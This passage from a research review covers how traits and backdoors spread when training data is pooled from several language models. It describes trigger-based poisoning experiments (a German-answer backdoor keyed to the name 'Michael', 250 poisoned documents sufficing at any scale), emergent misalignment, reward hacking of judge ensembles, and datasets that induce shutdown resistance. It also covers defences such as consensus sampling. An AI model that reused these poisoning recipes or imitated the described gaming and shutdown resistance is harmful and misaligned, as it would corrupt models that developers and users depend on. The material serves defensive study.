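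Ordinary prose can also pass a preference between model families when number sequences can't. The animal preference that reached 34% in Prasanna and colleagues' experiment passed from a Qwen teacher to a Llama student through chat and mathematics answers, even after filters had removed every answer that mentioned the animal or seemed to hint at it. Feng and colleagues discuss similar cases, in which people and language models could often find subtle traces of the preference by reading the data closely. If the Llama result has the same explanation, the answers contained detectable traces that the filters missed. Models from other families would then be safer sources than related models mainly because their traits are easier to detect in the text, and only if developers look carefully.

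## When clean data from other sources strengthens a trait

Adding clean text to a pool usually weakens a hidden trait, but it can also make one appear. *Homeopathic Learning*, by Clarke and colleagues, describes training examples that have no visible effect on their own but create a backdoor when combined with clean examples of the same kind. This is the main counterexample to the idea that mixing sources can only dilute their traits.

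### Number lists from a German-speaking teacher

The basic experiment is a variant of the owl experiment. Clarke and colleagues told a teacher model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and asked it to continue number sequences for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of integers, so these 5,000 *poisoned* examples contained no German. The *clean* examples were lists that the same model wrote without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. The researchers trained fresh copies of the model on the lists, then gave them ordinary requests, such as "Tell me a short story", with and without the name Michael.

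A student trained only on the 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. With 100,000 clean lists added, it answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt contained the name Michael, and never when the name was absent. Gemma-3-4b-it went from 0% to 98.7% in a similar test.

The extra training steps that come with a larger dataset don't explain the result. Students that trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture required still gave no German answers. A shortage of poisoned lists doesn't explain it either, because training on 100,000 of them without clean data never produced more than 4.0% German answers. The name was essential. When Clarke and colleagues removed names from all the examples, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried.

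They also kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The rate was 0% when all the lists were clean, 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and 0% when all were poisoned. The exact peak is uncertain because a second set of runs averaged 36.7% with 30% of the lists poisoned and peaked with 35% poisoned.

Clean data isn't always necessary. Gemma began to learn the backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists alone, and with 200,000 it answered Michael in German every time. Clean data also helps only when there are enough poisoned lists. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen learned the backdoor from 500 poisoned lists but not from 400.

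### Birds, cheating and handwritten digits

The same thing happened when the peculiarity was visible in the data. In one experiment, 600 poisoned examples gave obsolete bird names from Audubon's *Birds of America* when Michael asked for a bird. The clean examples gave other users names from the same book that are still in use. Earlier research had found that training on the obsolete names can make a model behave as if it lived in the 19th century.

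Another experiment used answers that cheat by exploiting a stated grading rule. Each came with an *inoculation prompt*, an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour during training so that the model won't adopt it in general. The clean examples were the untrained model's answers to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant prompt. Clarke and colleagues then measured broad misalignment on unrelated questions.

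The last experiment trained a small image classifier on digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. It then tested whether the patch would also make the classifier mistake a 5, 6, 8 or 9 for a 7.

| Experiment | Poisoned data alone, with trigger | Clean data added, with trigger | Clean data added, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| German answers (Qwen) | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
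| 19th-century persona (Qwen) | 8.1% | 71.9% | at most 6.1% |
| Broad misalignment (Qwen) | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Digits mistaken for 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | at most 0.3% |

The bird figures are probably too high, because the language model that judged the answers was lenient. A person checked 220 answers it had counted and found a coherent 19th-century persona in only 55.5%. Many of the others contained scraps of archaic language, which also appeared only for Michael.

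The misalignment result matters most for safety, though it is also the smallest. The untrained model already gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time under the inoculation prompt. The researchers reported each student's result from the best of five stages of training, which raised the rate slightly, to 5.4%, even for students trained only on clean data. The increase from 6.7% to 15.7% is still much larger. Extra training can't explain it either, because every student had 970 examples and the peak came when only 20% to 27% of them were poisoned.

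### The clean data has to provide a contrast

Clean data strengthens the trait most when it closely resembles the poisoned data but lacks the trigger and the trait. Replacing half the clean number lists with general instructions and answers lowered the rate of German answers from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers, and replacing all of them lowered it to 0%. In the cheating experiment, the misalignment rate was 15.7% with the original clean data and between 6.0% and 9.7% with four common datasets in its place. Correctly labelled examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9 didn't strengthen the digit backdoor, and the error rate fell to 6.2%.

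Clean examples can provide the contrast that strengthens a trait even when they come from a different source than the poisoned ones, though the effect was weaker in a further experiment. The teacher in that experiment had learned to be misaligned only when the user was Michael. Students trained on its number lists for Michael gave him misaligned answers up to 74.6% of the time when the same teacher wrote the clean lists for other users, and up to 33.6% of the time when the original, unmodified model wrote them.

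When developers pool text, answers from other sources dilute a visible habit, but they can also strengthen a trait tied to a cue by providing contrast.

### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple statistical model. Every poisoned example combines a task, such as continuing a number sequence, with a trigger, such as the name Michael, so these examples alone don't show which of the two goes with the trait. Clean examples show the task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the better explanation.

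To make this precise, set the strength of the trait in the poisoned examples to 1. Let x be the part that the student attributes to the task and y the part that it attributes to the trigger. Training then amounts to choosing the x and y that minimise

n_p(1 − x − y)² + q · n_c · x² + a · x² + c · y²

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The first term is the error on the poisoned examples and the second is the error on the clean ones. The factor q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The constants a and c set how strongly training resists changing the student's response to the task and to the trigger. The task is a much larger part of each example than a single name, so a small adjustment to the student is enough to attach the trait to it, and a is much smaller than c.

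Setting both derivatives to zero gives the part attributed to the trigger, which Clarke and colleagues call L:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, L is 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. The student attributes about 96% of the trait to the task, so the trait doesn't appear on the test questions, which don't involve number sequences. Adding 100,000 clean examples with q = 1 reduces the last term in the denominator from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 0.76. Unrelated clean data has q = 0, so it leaves L at 0.03.

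Measurements inside two Qwen students support this account. The German instruction shifts the model's activations by 736 units. A student trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone moved 100 units in the German direction on prompts with Michael's name and 51 units on prompts with other names. Neither shift was large enough to affect its answers. A student trained on the mixture moved 600 units on prompts with Michael's name, while its shift on prompts with other names was almost at right angles to the German direction.

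The model does not explain all the results. It predicts that poisoned data alone is never enough to teach the backdoor, but Gemma learned it from 50,000 poisoned lists alone. It also predicts that adding clean data never weakens the backdoor. But with only 500 poisoned lists, raising the number of clean lists from 50,000 to 200,000 lowered the highest German rates from 16% to between 0% and 2%. With 200,000 clean lists, most training steps included no poisoned list, so extreme dilution can still weaken the backdoor.

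### Hiding a trait and creating one

Clean data can also restrict a trait that the student would have learned anyway. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of ordinary helpful answers and insecure code, the standard cause of emergent misalignment. The mixtures seemed to solve the problem on standard questions, where misalignment stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 even when 90% of the data was insecure code.

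The result changed when a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, which resembles the training data. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2% of the time. GPT-4o's rate was nearly as high as the 25.0% it reached with 90% insecure code. Mixing in clean data had hidden the trait when the prompt lacked this cue, but had hardly weakened it when the cue was present.

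The digit classifier shows both effects in the same training runs. Without clean data, it labelled 83.5% of unpatched digits from 0 to 4 as 7, because it had learned to connect those digits with the false label. Clean examples limited this error to patched digits. The same examples also created a response to the patch on 5, 6, 8 and 9, which the researchers had never poisoned and where that response had been mostly absent.

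On average, misalignment in the insecure-code models rose with the share of insecure code. But on some questions GPT-4o was most misaligned at an intermediate share, and repeated runs confirmed that this wasn't noise. So in larger models too, a diluted mixture can be worse than a concentrated one, at least on some questions.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

In other experiments, clean data made almost no difference. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. At every size, 250 of these documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the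 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how often the backdoor worked, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

The likely reason is that clean data without the trigger doesn't contradict the backdoor. If only one source uses a phrase, the student can learn what follows it only from that source's examples, however small their share of the pool. Likewise, in the regression formula, once there is plenty of similar clean data, L is close to 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples.

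A developer therefore can't assume that a source is harmless because it contributes only 1% of a large pool. However, further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether backdoors from the first round of training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

### When a source's own habits are the trigger

Clarke and colleagues predict that the strengthening effect could occur by accident when a student learns from several specialist teachers. Text from a flawed specialist would act as the poisoned data, with its domain as the trigger, and text from the other specialists would act as the clean data. The student might then show the flaw only in that domain. A template or tag that only one source uses could also serve as the trigger, and perhaps so could a source's style.

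The researchers haven't tested this prediction. Their language experiments used two small models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, purpose-built data and, in most cases, only one trigger name, Michael. Nearly all the experiments trained LoRA adapters. When the researchers trained all of Gemma's weights instead, it also learned to answer Michael in German, but in six of nine runs it later stopped.

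Clean data may also be less likely to strengthen a trait when the source models specialise in different domains. Mathematics problems and chat requests are different tasks, so one specialist's text may contrast only weakly with another's. Routing by domain could still pass on the flaw undiluted, but the other teachers might do little to strengthen it. The effect seems more likely when several sources answer the same kinds of prompts and one of them uses a distinctive template.

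Models trained on many datasets can have accidental triggers. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced odd behaviour in the open model Tülu 3 to peculiarities of individual datasets. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the model's fine-tuning data, and 85% of those uses came from one programming dataset. Tülu 3 sometimes responded to formal language with code that nobody had requested.

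In another case, 23% of the prompts in one mathematics dataset used the typesetting language LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics data. Most of the first dataset's answers also used a software tool that Tülu 3 can't run. Adding LaTeX to ordinary problems made the model use the tool 50% more often and lowered its accuracy, because it invented the tool's results. These examples show that a dataset's format can become an unintended trigger for a habit, though they don't show that the other datasets strengthened the habits.

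### Why checking each source separately can fail

A developer might train a trial student on each source's data and reject any source whose student misbehaves. The German teacher's 5,000 lists would pass this test, even if the developer knew to include the name Michael. The clean lists would pass too, and the effect appears only when a student is trained on both.

Reading a dataset is not a reliable way to tell how it will change a model's behaviour. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to find 6,575 small datasets that change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, many of which look like ordinary training data. They showed samples to machine-learning researchers and asked them to choose, from a list of eight, a behaviour that each dataset would cause. The researchers were right in 63% of trials. Random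 guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets caused several of the listed behaviours.

A frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 86%. Part of its advantage came from often choosing resistance to shutdown, which two-thirds of the datasets caused. When only the behaviour that the search had aimed for counted as correct, the model scored 57% and the researchers 21%, with 12.5% expected by chance. Ye and colleagues selected these datasets for their surprising effects, so ordinary data should be easier to judge. But each dataset had its effect on its own. An effect that depends on the rest of the pool should be harder to predict, since someone who reads one source's data can't see the other data it will contrast with.

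Developers therefore need to test a student trained on the full mixture, with prompts that use each source's domains, templates and system prompts. Standard questions alone would have missed nearly all the misalignment in the insecure-code mixtures.

### Removing or sharing the cues

Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify a source, such as tags and templates, before mixing the data. They leave this to future work, but their experiment without names is encouraging because removing the one cue that mattered eliminated the backdoor. However, they knew which cue to remove, and a developer usually wouldn't.

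Another option is to add the cue to clean examples as well. Suppose that n_s clean examples contain both the task and the trigger. Adding their error, n_s(x + y)², to the quantity that training minimises changes the result to

L = [n_p/(n_p + n_s)] / (1 + c/(n_p + n_s) + c/(a + q · n_c))

Clean lists dilute the trait in the ordinary way when they also contain the name. With the earlier values and 100,000 clean lists without the name, adding 5,000 clean lists with the name lowers L from 0.76 to 0.43. Adding 45,000 lowers it to about 0.10, which equals the share of lists with the name that are poisoned.

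Experiments on related problems are consistent with this. After Tülu 3 learned from about 250 examples to reject false claims about who invented something, it also rejected true claims phrased the same way. Murray and colleagues reduced the error by adding examples of accepting true claims in that format.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues tested both kinds of clean example with inoculation prompts in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. Safe answers under a variety of other prompts made prompts similar to the inoculation prompt less likely to trigger the unwanted trait, but the exact inoculation prompt still triggered it. Safe answers under the inoculation prompt made that prompt a less reliable trigger.

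Some cues are hard to remove. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a classifier could identify which model had written a text with high accuracy, and that shuffling the words hardly reduced it. According to *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026), such traces can survive paraphrasing or translation, so a student will still be able to tell the sources apart after tags are deleted. But these traces are in the answers, so a user's prompt is less likely to contain them than to contain a template or a subject. Developers can easily standardise templates, but they can't remove a subject from the data, so they have to spread it across several sources.

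## How selection and repeated training can strengthen shared traits

Plain averaging leaves a shared trait about as strong as it is in the average source, but two common steps in building models can make it stronger. Developers often train a model to score well with several judges, which rewards any flaw the judges have in common. They also train new models partly on the output of earlier ones, so a small increase in each generation can compound.

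### Optimising against several judges

Many developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use reinforcement learning to make another model's answers score highly. A simpler method, *best-of-n*, generates n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods favour high scores, whatever the reason for them. If a reward model gives undeserved points to long answers, the answers get longer and the score keeps rising while their real quality stalls or falls. Researchers call this *reward hacking* or overoptimisation.

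Using the average score of several reward models, an *ensemble*, should help when only one of them gives undeserved points. The usual training objective shows by how much. It maximises the score R(y) of the answers minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. The best possible model then gives each answer y a probability proportional to

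π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/λ)

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability. Suppose that k of n reward models give b extra points to answers written as lists, and that answers with and without lists otherwise score alike. Training then multiplies the odds of a list by

exp(kb / (nλ))

If 8% of answers start out as lists and the bonus raises this to 50% when all five reward models give it, the same bonus from only one model raises it to 12%. Halving λ raises these figures to 92% and 19%. An ensemble therefore dilutes one member's flaw but not a flaw they all share, and stronger optimisation amplifies both.

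In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that, as independently drawn reward models are added to the ensemble, the trained model's true quality approaches what training on their expected score would produce. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but any bias in the expected score remains. The guarantee also weakens under strong optimisation, because the constant in the underlying bound can grow exponentially as λ shrinks.

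### Reward-model ensembles in 2023 and 2024

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds. A larger reward model with 7 billion parameters, used in place of human raters, labelled the training data and measured the final quality. The researchers compared three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.

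In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles improved final quality by about 30% over single reward models. The improvement was about 75% when the researchers mislabelled 25% of the training data to imitate disagreement between people. With these wrong labels, quality under the plain mean began to fall as n grew, perhaps partly because all five reward models had trained on the same errors. The two more cautious rules prevented this decline. With reinforcement learning, these rules also needed a divergence penalty, but only one-twentieth as large as a single reward model required.

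This design can't detect every shared flaw. If the larger model itself scored long answers too highly, the experiment would have counted longer answers as better.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much the variety within an ensemble matters. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task.

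The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they often disagreed about which of several answers was best. Pairs of the largest reward models picked the same summary out of 16 in 57% of cases if they shared their pretraining and 40% if they didn't. Five reward models with separate pretraining also made a better ensemble than five with shared pretraining. The table shows how often the answer chosen by best-of-n beat an ordinary answer from the starting model, according to a larger reward model.

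| Task and size of reward models | Single reward model | Five, shared pretraining | Five, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant answers, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant answers, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
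| Assistant answers, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

For summaries, separate pretraining more than doubled the gain over a single reward model. The larger reward model may have shared some errors with the smaller ones because they were trained on the same preference data. When PaLM 2 judged the results for the largest reward models instead, ensembles still beat single models, but the two kinds of ensemble didn't differ significantly on assistant answers.

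Reward models that were pretrained separately still shared flaws. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Three of the five reward models had the same effect when used alone, and adding the other two did not visibly dilute it. On the summary task, outputs doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the training data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. When the researchers rewarded factual accuracy instead, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, so there was less in them that could be wrong.

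Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes answers far from anything in the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same mistaken way. The models' scores are then similar, so penalizing differences between them can't help.

An ensemble also takes more computing power to run than a single model. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) avoided this by averaging the reward models' weights. A model trained against the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained against a single reward model. Averaging more reward models, up to ten, raised the peak quality and delayed the later decline. Ramé and colleagues argue that weight averaging also removes what each reward model has memorised differently from mislabelled examples, much as averaging weakened the memory of unshared news articles in the experiments by Zaman and colleagues.

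But weight averaging works only when the reward models share their pretraining, so a developer who chooses it gives up the differences in pretraining that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests. The members of some ensembles share even more than pretraining. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one reward model with three separate output layers did about as well as three complete reward models. The shared design saves computing power, but the result also suggests that three complete reward models may add little variety if they are fine-tunes of the same base.

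### Judges from different developers

The ensembles of 2023 and 2024 combined closely related models, and judges from different companies might share fewer flaws. Yue and Vance (2026) tested this in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, a study of 814 training runs. They used reinforcement learning to teach two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The judges were language models without access to the correct answers. A model earned one point for an answer the judge accepted, half a point for abstaining, and none for a rejected answer. In the strictest setting, a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

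Yue and Vance then asked for the capitals of 270 former states, such as Yugoslavia, and 65 present-day ones. None of these questions had appeared in training. For the capitals that Llama had answered correctly before training, the table shows the share of those correct answers that each judge would reject and the share of the questions that Llama refused to answer after training with that judge.

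| Judge | Former states: judge rejects | Former states: Llama refuses | Present-day states: judge rejects | Present-day states: Llama refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 87% | 98% | 14% | 1% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 86% | 94% | 9% | 6% |
| Gemma 4 | 63% | 91% | 12% | 1% |
| OLMo 2 | 84% | 89% | 46% | 5% |
| Majority of five judges | – | 95% | – | 4% |

Training turned the judges' partial tendencies into nearly consistent behavior. Llama refused more often than its judge rejected answers where the judge rejected most of them, and less often where the judge rejected fewer than half. A majority vote of five judges from different developers did not help, because the judges shared the flaw. For each of the four judges in the table, at least two of the other three also rejected 76% to 88% of the correct answers it rejected. The trained Qwen model refused 85% of the former-state capitals it knew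 under the majority vote, compared with 53% to 82% under single judges.

Strictness alone explains part of this. When Yue and Vance rejected answers at random until the models abstained equally often overall, Qwen refused 19% of the questions about former-state capitals and Llama refused 50%. Qwen also amplified the judges' flaw less than Llama did, and it usually refused these questions less often than its judge rejected answers to them.

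Just twelve of the 750 training questions were enough to produce the effect. They asked for former-state capitals that Llama could already name. With a more lenient grader, Llama refused 5% of the unseen capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them, with nothing else changed. After training with the strict Qwen judge, Llama could still name most of the capitals it refused to give, answering 94% of them correctly when the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know".

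Not every error by a judge spreads like this. When a judge rewarded a particular wrong answer, the model learned that answer for that question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. Selection seems to amplify flaws that follow a pattern the model can recognise, such as a type of question or a style of answer. An overall error rate doesn't reveal such a pattern, so developers need to break down a judge's errors by type before training with it.

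Using a better judge helped more than adding more judges. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, at its ordinary threshold, neither model refused any of the capitals it knew. Training without a judge also worked fairly well. Yue and Vance took 32 answers to each question from the untrained model and rewarded it for giving its own most common answer, or for abstaining when fewer than 20 agreed. The models then refused only 9% and 11% of the former-state capitals, and on average did almost as well as models trained with the correct answers. These experiments covered short factual answers from fairly small models. In one attempt with a refusal task, the judges' rejections didn't concentrate on particular categories, so it remains unclear how common such shared patterns are.

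Judges from different families have some advantage. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested whether a second model could correct a Qwen judge misled by cues such as an appeal to authority. A second model from another family did better than one from the judge's own family on three of the four biases tested. But the test covered only the judgments, not what a model learns from training on them.

### How a small gain compounds

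Repeated training can strengthen a trait even without strong selection. Suppose that ten models write equal shares of the training text for the next ten, and that each new model shows a trait as often as the text it trained on. If only one of the first ten models has the trait, at a rate of 50%, the pooled text shows it 5% of the time, and so do all ten new models. The average rate hasn't changed, but every new model has the trait, so a developer can no longer avoid it by choosing a different source.

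If g is 1.1, ten rounds multiply the trait's rate by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, so the 5% becomes 13%. These numbers are hypothetical. In reality, g would vary between traits and rounds, and growth would slow as the rate approached 100%.

A judge with a slight lean is enough to produce such a gain. Suppose that developers draw two answers from the pool for each prompt and keep the one a judge prefers. When exactly one of the two shows the trait, the judge picks that one with probability q. A trait with rate t then appears in

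t² + 2t(1 − t)q

of the chosen answers, which is about 2qt when the trait is rare. With q = 55%, g is therefore about 1.1. If all the developers' judges lean this way, a trait at 5% reaches 12% after ten rounds and 50% after about thirty. If only one judge in ten does, ten rounds raise it to just 5.5%. Variety among judges can therefore slow the growth, but only if they don't share the lean.

Adding fresh human text can stop the growth. Let h be the human share of each round's training text and u the rate at which human text shows the trait. The rate then changes from t to

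g · ((1 − h)t + hu)

in each round. If human text never shows the trait, it shrinks whenever g(1 − h) is below 1. For g = 1.1, this requires a human share of just over 9%. If human text also shows the trait, adding it only sets a limit on how far the trait can grow.

| Human share of training text | Trait's rate in human text | Rate after ten rounds, from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 13.0% |
| 10% | 0% | 4.5% |
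| 20% | 0% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 5% | 8.0% |

In the last case, the rate eventually settles at 9.2%, almost twice the human rate.

### Does training on model-written text reinforce biases?

Experiments don't support a constant gain above 1. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, found that one round of training on synthetic data did not consistently strengthen a known flaw, though they had expected it to. They used Llama-2-7B models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such models often label the second sentence as following from the first merely because the first contains all its words. "The doctor paid the actor" has the same words as "The actor paid the doctor" but doesn't follow from it.

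One copy of the model wrote synthetic training examples, and other copies trained on up to 73,080 of them. Zhang and Pavlick repeated this with six versions of the model that had seen different amounts of the original data beforehand. They expected scores to rise on an ordinary test and fall on a test designed to expose the habit. This happened clearly for only one version. On the test for the habit, however, the original data usually raised scores more, or lowered them less, than the synthetic data did.

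One ordinary round of generation did little to reinforce the habit, and Zhang and Pavlick's counts of the training examples suggest why. The overlapping wording appeared in 3.9% of the synthetic examples where the second sentence followed from the first, compared with 1.6% in the original data. But it also became more common in the other examples, so it was hardly more reliable as a clue. The correct label was "follows" in about 92% of the synthetic examples with overlapping words, compared with 90% in the original data. When Zhang and Pavlick selected synthetic examples so that the pattern predicted the label perfectly, the habit became much stronger, and accuracy on the sentences where it fails fell toward zero.

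### Several models over many rounds

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, studied repeated training over 20 generations. For each generation, they picked a fresh base model at random from four families (Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon), all with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 4,000 posts from a growing pool, then added some of its output and some new human posts to the pool. Later models therefore learned from text by several earlier ones.

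To study political bias, the researchers used tweets by US senators and varied the share written from the left or the right. Another language model rated the political lean of the output. The direction of change depended on the starting point:

| Average lean of the human tweets | Change by the last generation |
|---|---|
| Strongly left or strongly right | Bias became weaker |
| Moderately left | Bias became stronger |
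| Moderately right | Bias reversed |

No single gain can produce all three outcomes. They look more like movement toward a point somewhat left of neutral, perhaps because the base models share that lean. A bias beyond that point weakens, while one closer to neutral grows until it reaches it. The share of strongly partisan tweets fell over the generations and the share of neutral ones rose, so much of the change came from neutral tweets replacing extreme ones. The rating model's own lean may have affected where neutral appeared to be.

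Other studies have found that traits can grow stronger. Kovač and colleagues, for example, cite work by Wang and others in which recursive fine-tuning amplified bias. The results could differ because of where the models started relative to the level at which a trait settles, so a developer can't infer from one trait's decline that another will also decline.

Kovač and colleagues also measured how fresh human data affected the quality and variety of the output. On one collection of tweets, both hardly changed over 20 generations when models wrote one-sixteenth of the newly added text. The losses were larger at one-eighth and one-quarter, and levelled off once models wrote half or more. Losses were small on a collection of Reddit posts and another of senators' tweets. On Wikipedia text, the largest losses came at intermediate shares of model-written text, so more human data didn't always help.

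The human text may also need to be the same kind of text as the output a developer wants to protect. When the researchers trained models on Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter text together, they found 21 significant links between properties of the human data and later changes in the output. Only three of them linked human data from one website to changes in output for another. Adding many human encyclopedia articles might therefore do little to stop a trait from growing in chat answers.

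It is less clear whether a wider variety of models would slow the growth of shared traits. The main experiments always used the same four model families and did not compare chains that used one family with chains that used many.

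## Keeping only what the sources agree on

A consensus rule discards whatever too few sources support, so it can completely remove a flaw that only one source has, whereas averaging usually just shrinks it. But the rule also discards good answers that only one source would give, and it can't remove flaws that the sources share.

### Consensus sampling

The idea grew out of work on copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, split a training set so that no protected work was in both halves, and trained a model on each half. Each model memorised some of the works in its half. A copy of a protected picture that one model memorised is extremely unlikely under the other, so a combined model limited to outputs that are plausible under both should almost never produce it.

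Kalai and colleagues extended this to sources that may be malicious. Their algorithm, *consensus sampling*, takes k models and an assumed number s of safe ones, without knowing which they are. In each round it picks a model at random, draws a complete answer from it, and computes the probability that every model gives to that answer. It accepts the answer with probability

(mean of the s smallest probabilities) / (mean of all k probabilities)

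and otherwise starts another round. If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

Suppose s is nine for the ten teachers from earlier, one of which cheats on half of its tasks. The nine clean teachers give a cheating answer zero probability, so the algorithm never accepts it. If they all give an honest answer the same probability and the cheating teacher gives it half as much, the algorithm accepts that answer 99% of the time.

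Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average chance among the s safest models. In one round, the chance of drawing a given answer is the mean of the k models' probabilities for it, and the acceptance step reduces this to the mean of the s smallest. That can't exceed the mean over any s models, including the safest ones, and there are at most R rounds. The bound holds for every possible set of unsafe answers, so nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance.

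The guarantee is most useful against rare disasters. If the safest models give an unsafe answer once in a million times, ten rounds raise this to at most once in 100,000. If they do so 5% of the time, the bound is 50%, which is too high to be much help. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s of the models for it to get through. Kalai and colleagues expect less protection against jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safety training, because some of these work on many models at once.

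### Overlap and abstention

How often the algorithm abstains depends on how much the safe models overlap. Their overlap is the sum, over all possible answers, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives to each answer. If two of three models are safe and they overlap by 20%, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9ᴿ, or at most 35% after ten rounds. More rounds reduce abstention but loosen the safety bound in proportion to the number of rounds.

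The method's main practical weakness is that the source models may overlap too little. Small differences in wording accumulate over a long text, so two harmless models may give very different probabilities to almost any particular answer. According to Kalai and colleagues, the earlier copyright experiments found little overlap even between models trained with identical methods. Models should overlap much more on yes-or-no decisions and other tightly specified answers.

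Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on an image generator with three sources, one of which hid a 20-digit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 attempts. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. But the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly, and the third put all its probability on its own picture, which made it easy to reject. Kalai and colleagues call the test a sanity check.

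*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a successor to consensus sampling that never abstains. If every round fails, it returns one of the better-supported candidates. In simulations where most models were safe, a safe model supplied the answer 82.9% of the time, compared with 20.4% under consensus sampling, which abstained on 71.8% of requests. If these percentages all refer to the same requests, unsafe models answered 7.8% of them under consensus sampling and 17.1% under the new method. Removing abstention made the system more useful but also let through more answers from unsafe models.

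### Agreement one token at a time

Narang and colleagues apply consensus to single tokens and use it to write new training data. Their method, *multi-source consensus distillation*, has three stages:

1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each source's dataset. These copies are the teachers.
2. Write a new answer to each prompt in the datasets, choosing every token by a consensus rule applied to the teachers' probabilities.
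3. Train a fresh copy of the base model on the new answers.

The student doesn't train on the original answers or start from any teacher's weights. Once trained, it runs as a single model, whereas applying the consensus rule directly requires running every teacher for every token.

Narang and colleagues propose two main rules. The *minimum rule* scores each token by the lowest probability that any teacher gives it. The *base-relative rule* compares each teacher's probability for a token with the base model's. If all the teachers raise the probability, the rule applies the smallest rise, and if they all lower it, the rule applies the smallest fall. If they disagree on the direction, the token keeps its probability under the base model. Both rules then rescale the scores to add up to 100%.

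In the following example, both teachers have learned to tell a joke, but only teacher A has learned to insert an advertisement.

| Next token | Base model | Teacher A | Teacher B | Plain mean | Minimum rule | Base-relative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts a joke | 10% | 50% | 60% | 55% | 76.9% | 55.6% |
| Starts an advertisement | 5% | 40% | 5% | 22.5% | 7.7% | 5.6% |
| Anything else | 85% | 10% | 35% | 22.5% | 15.4% | 38.9% |

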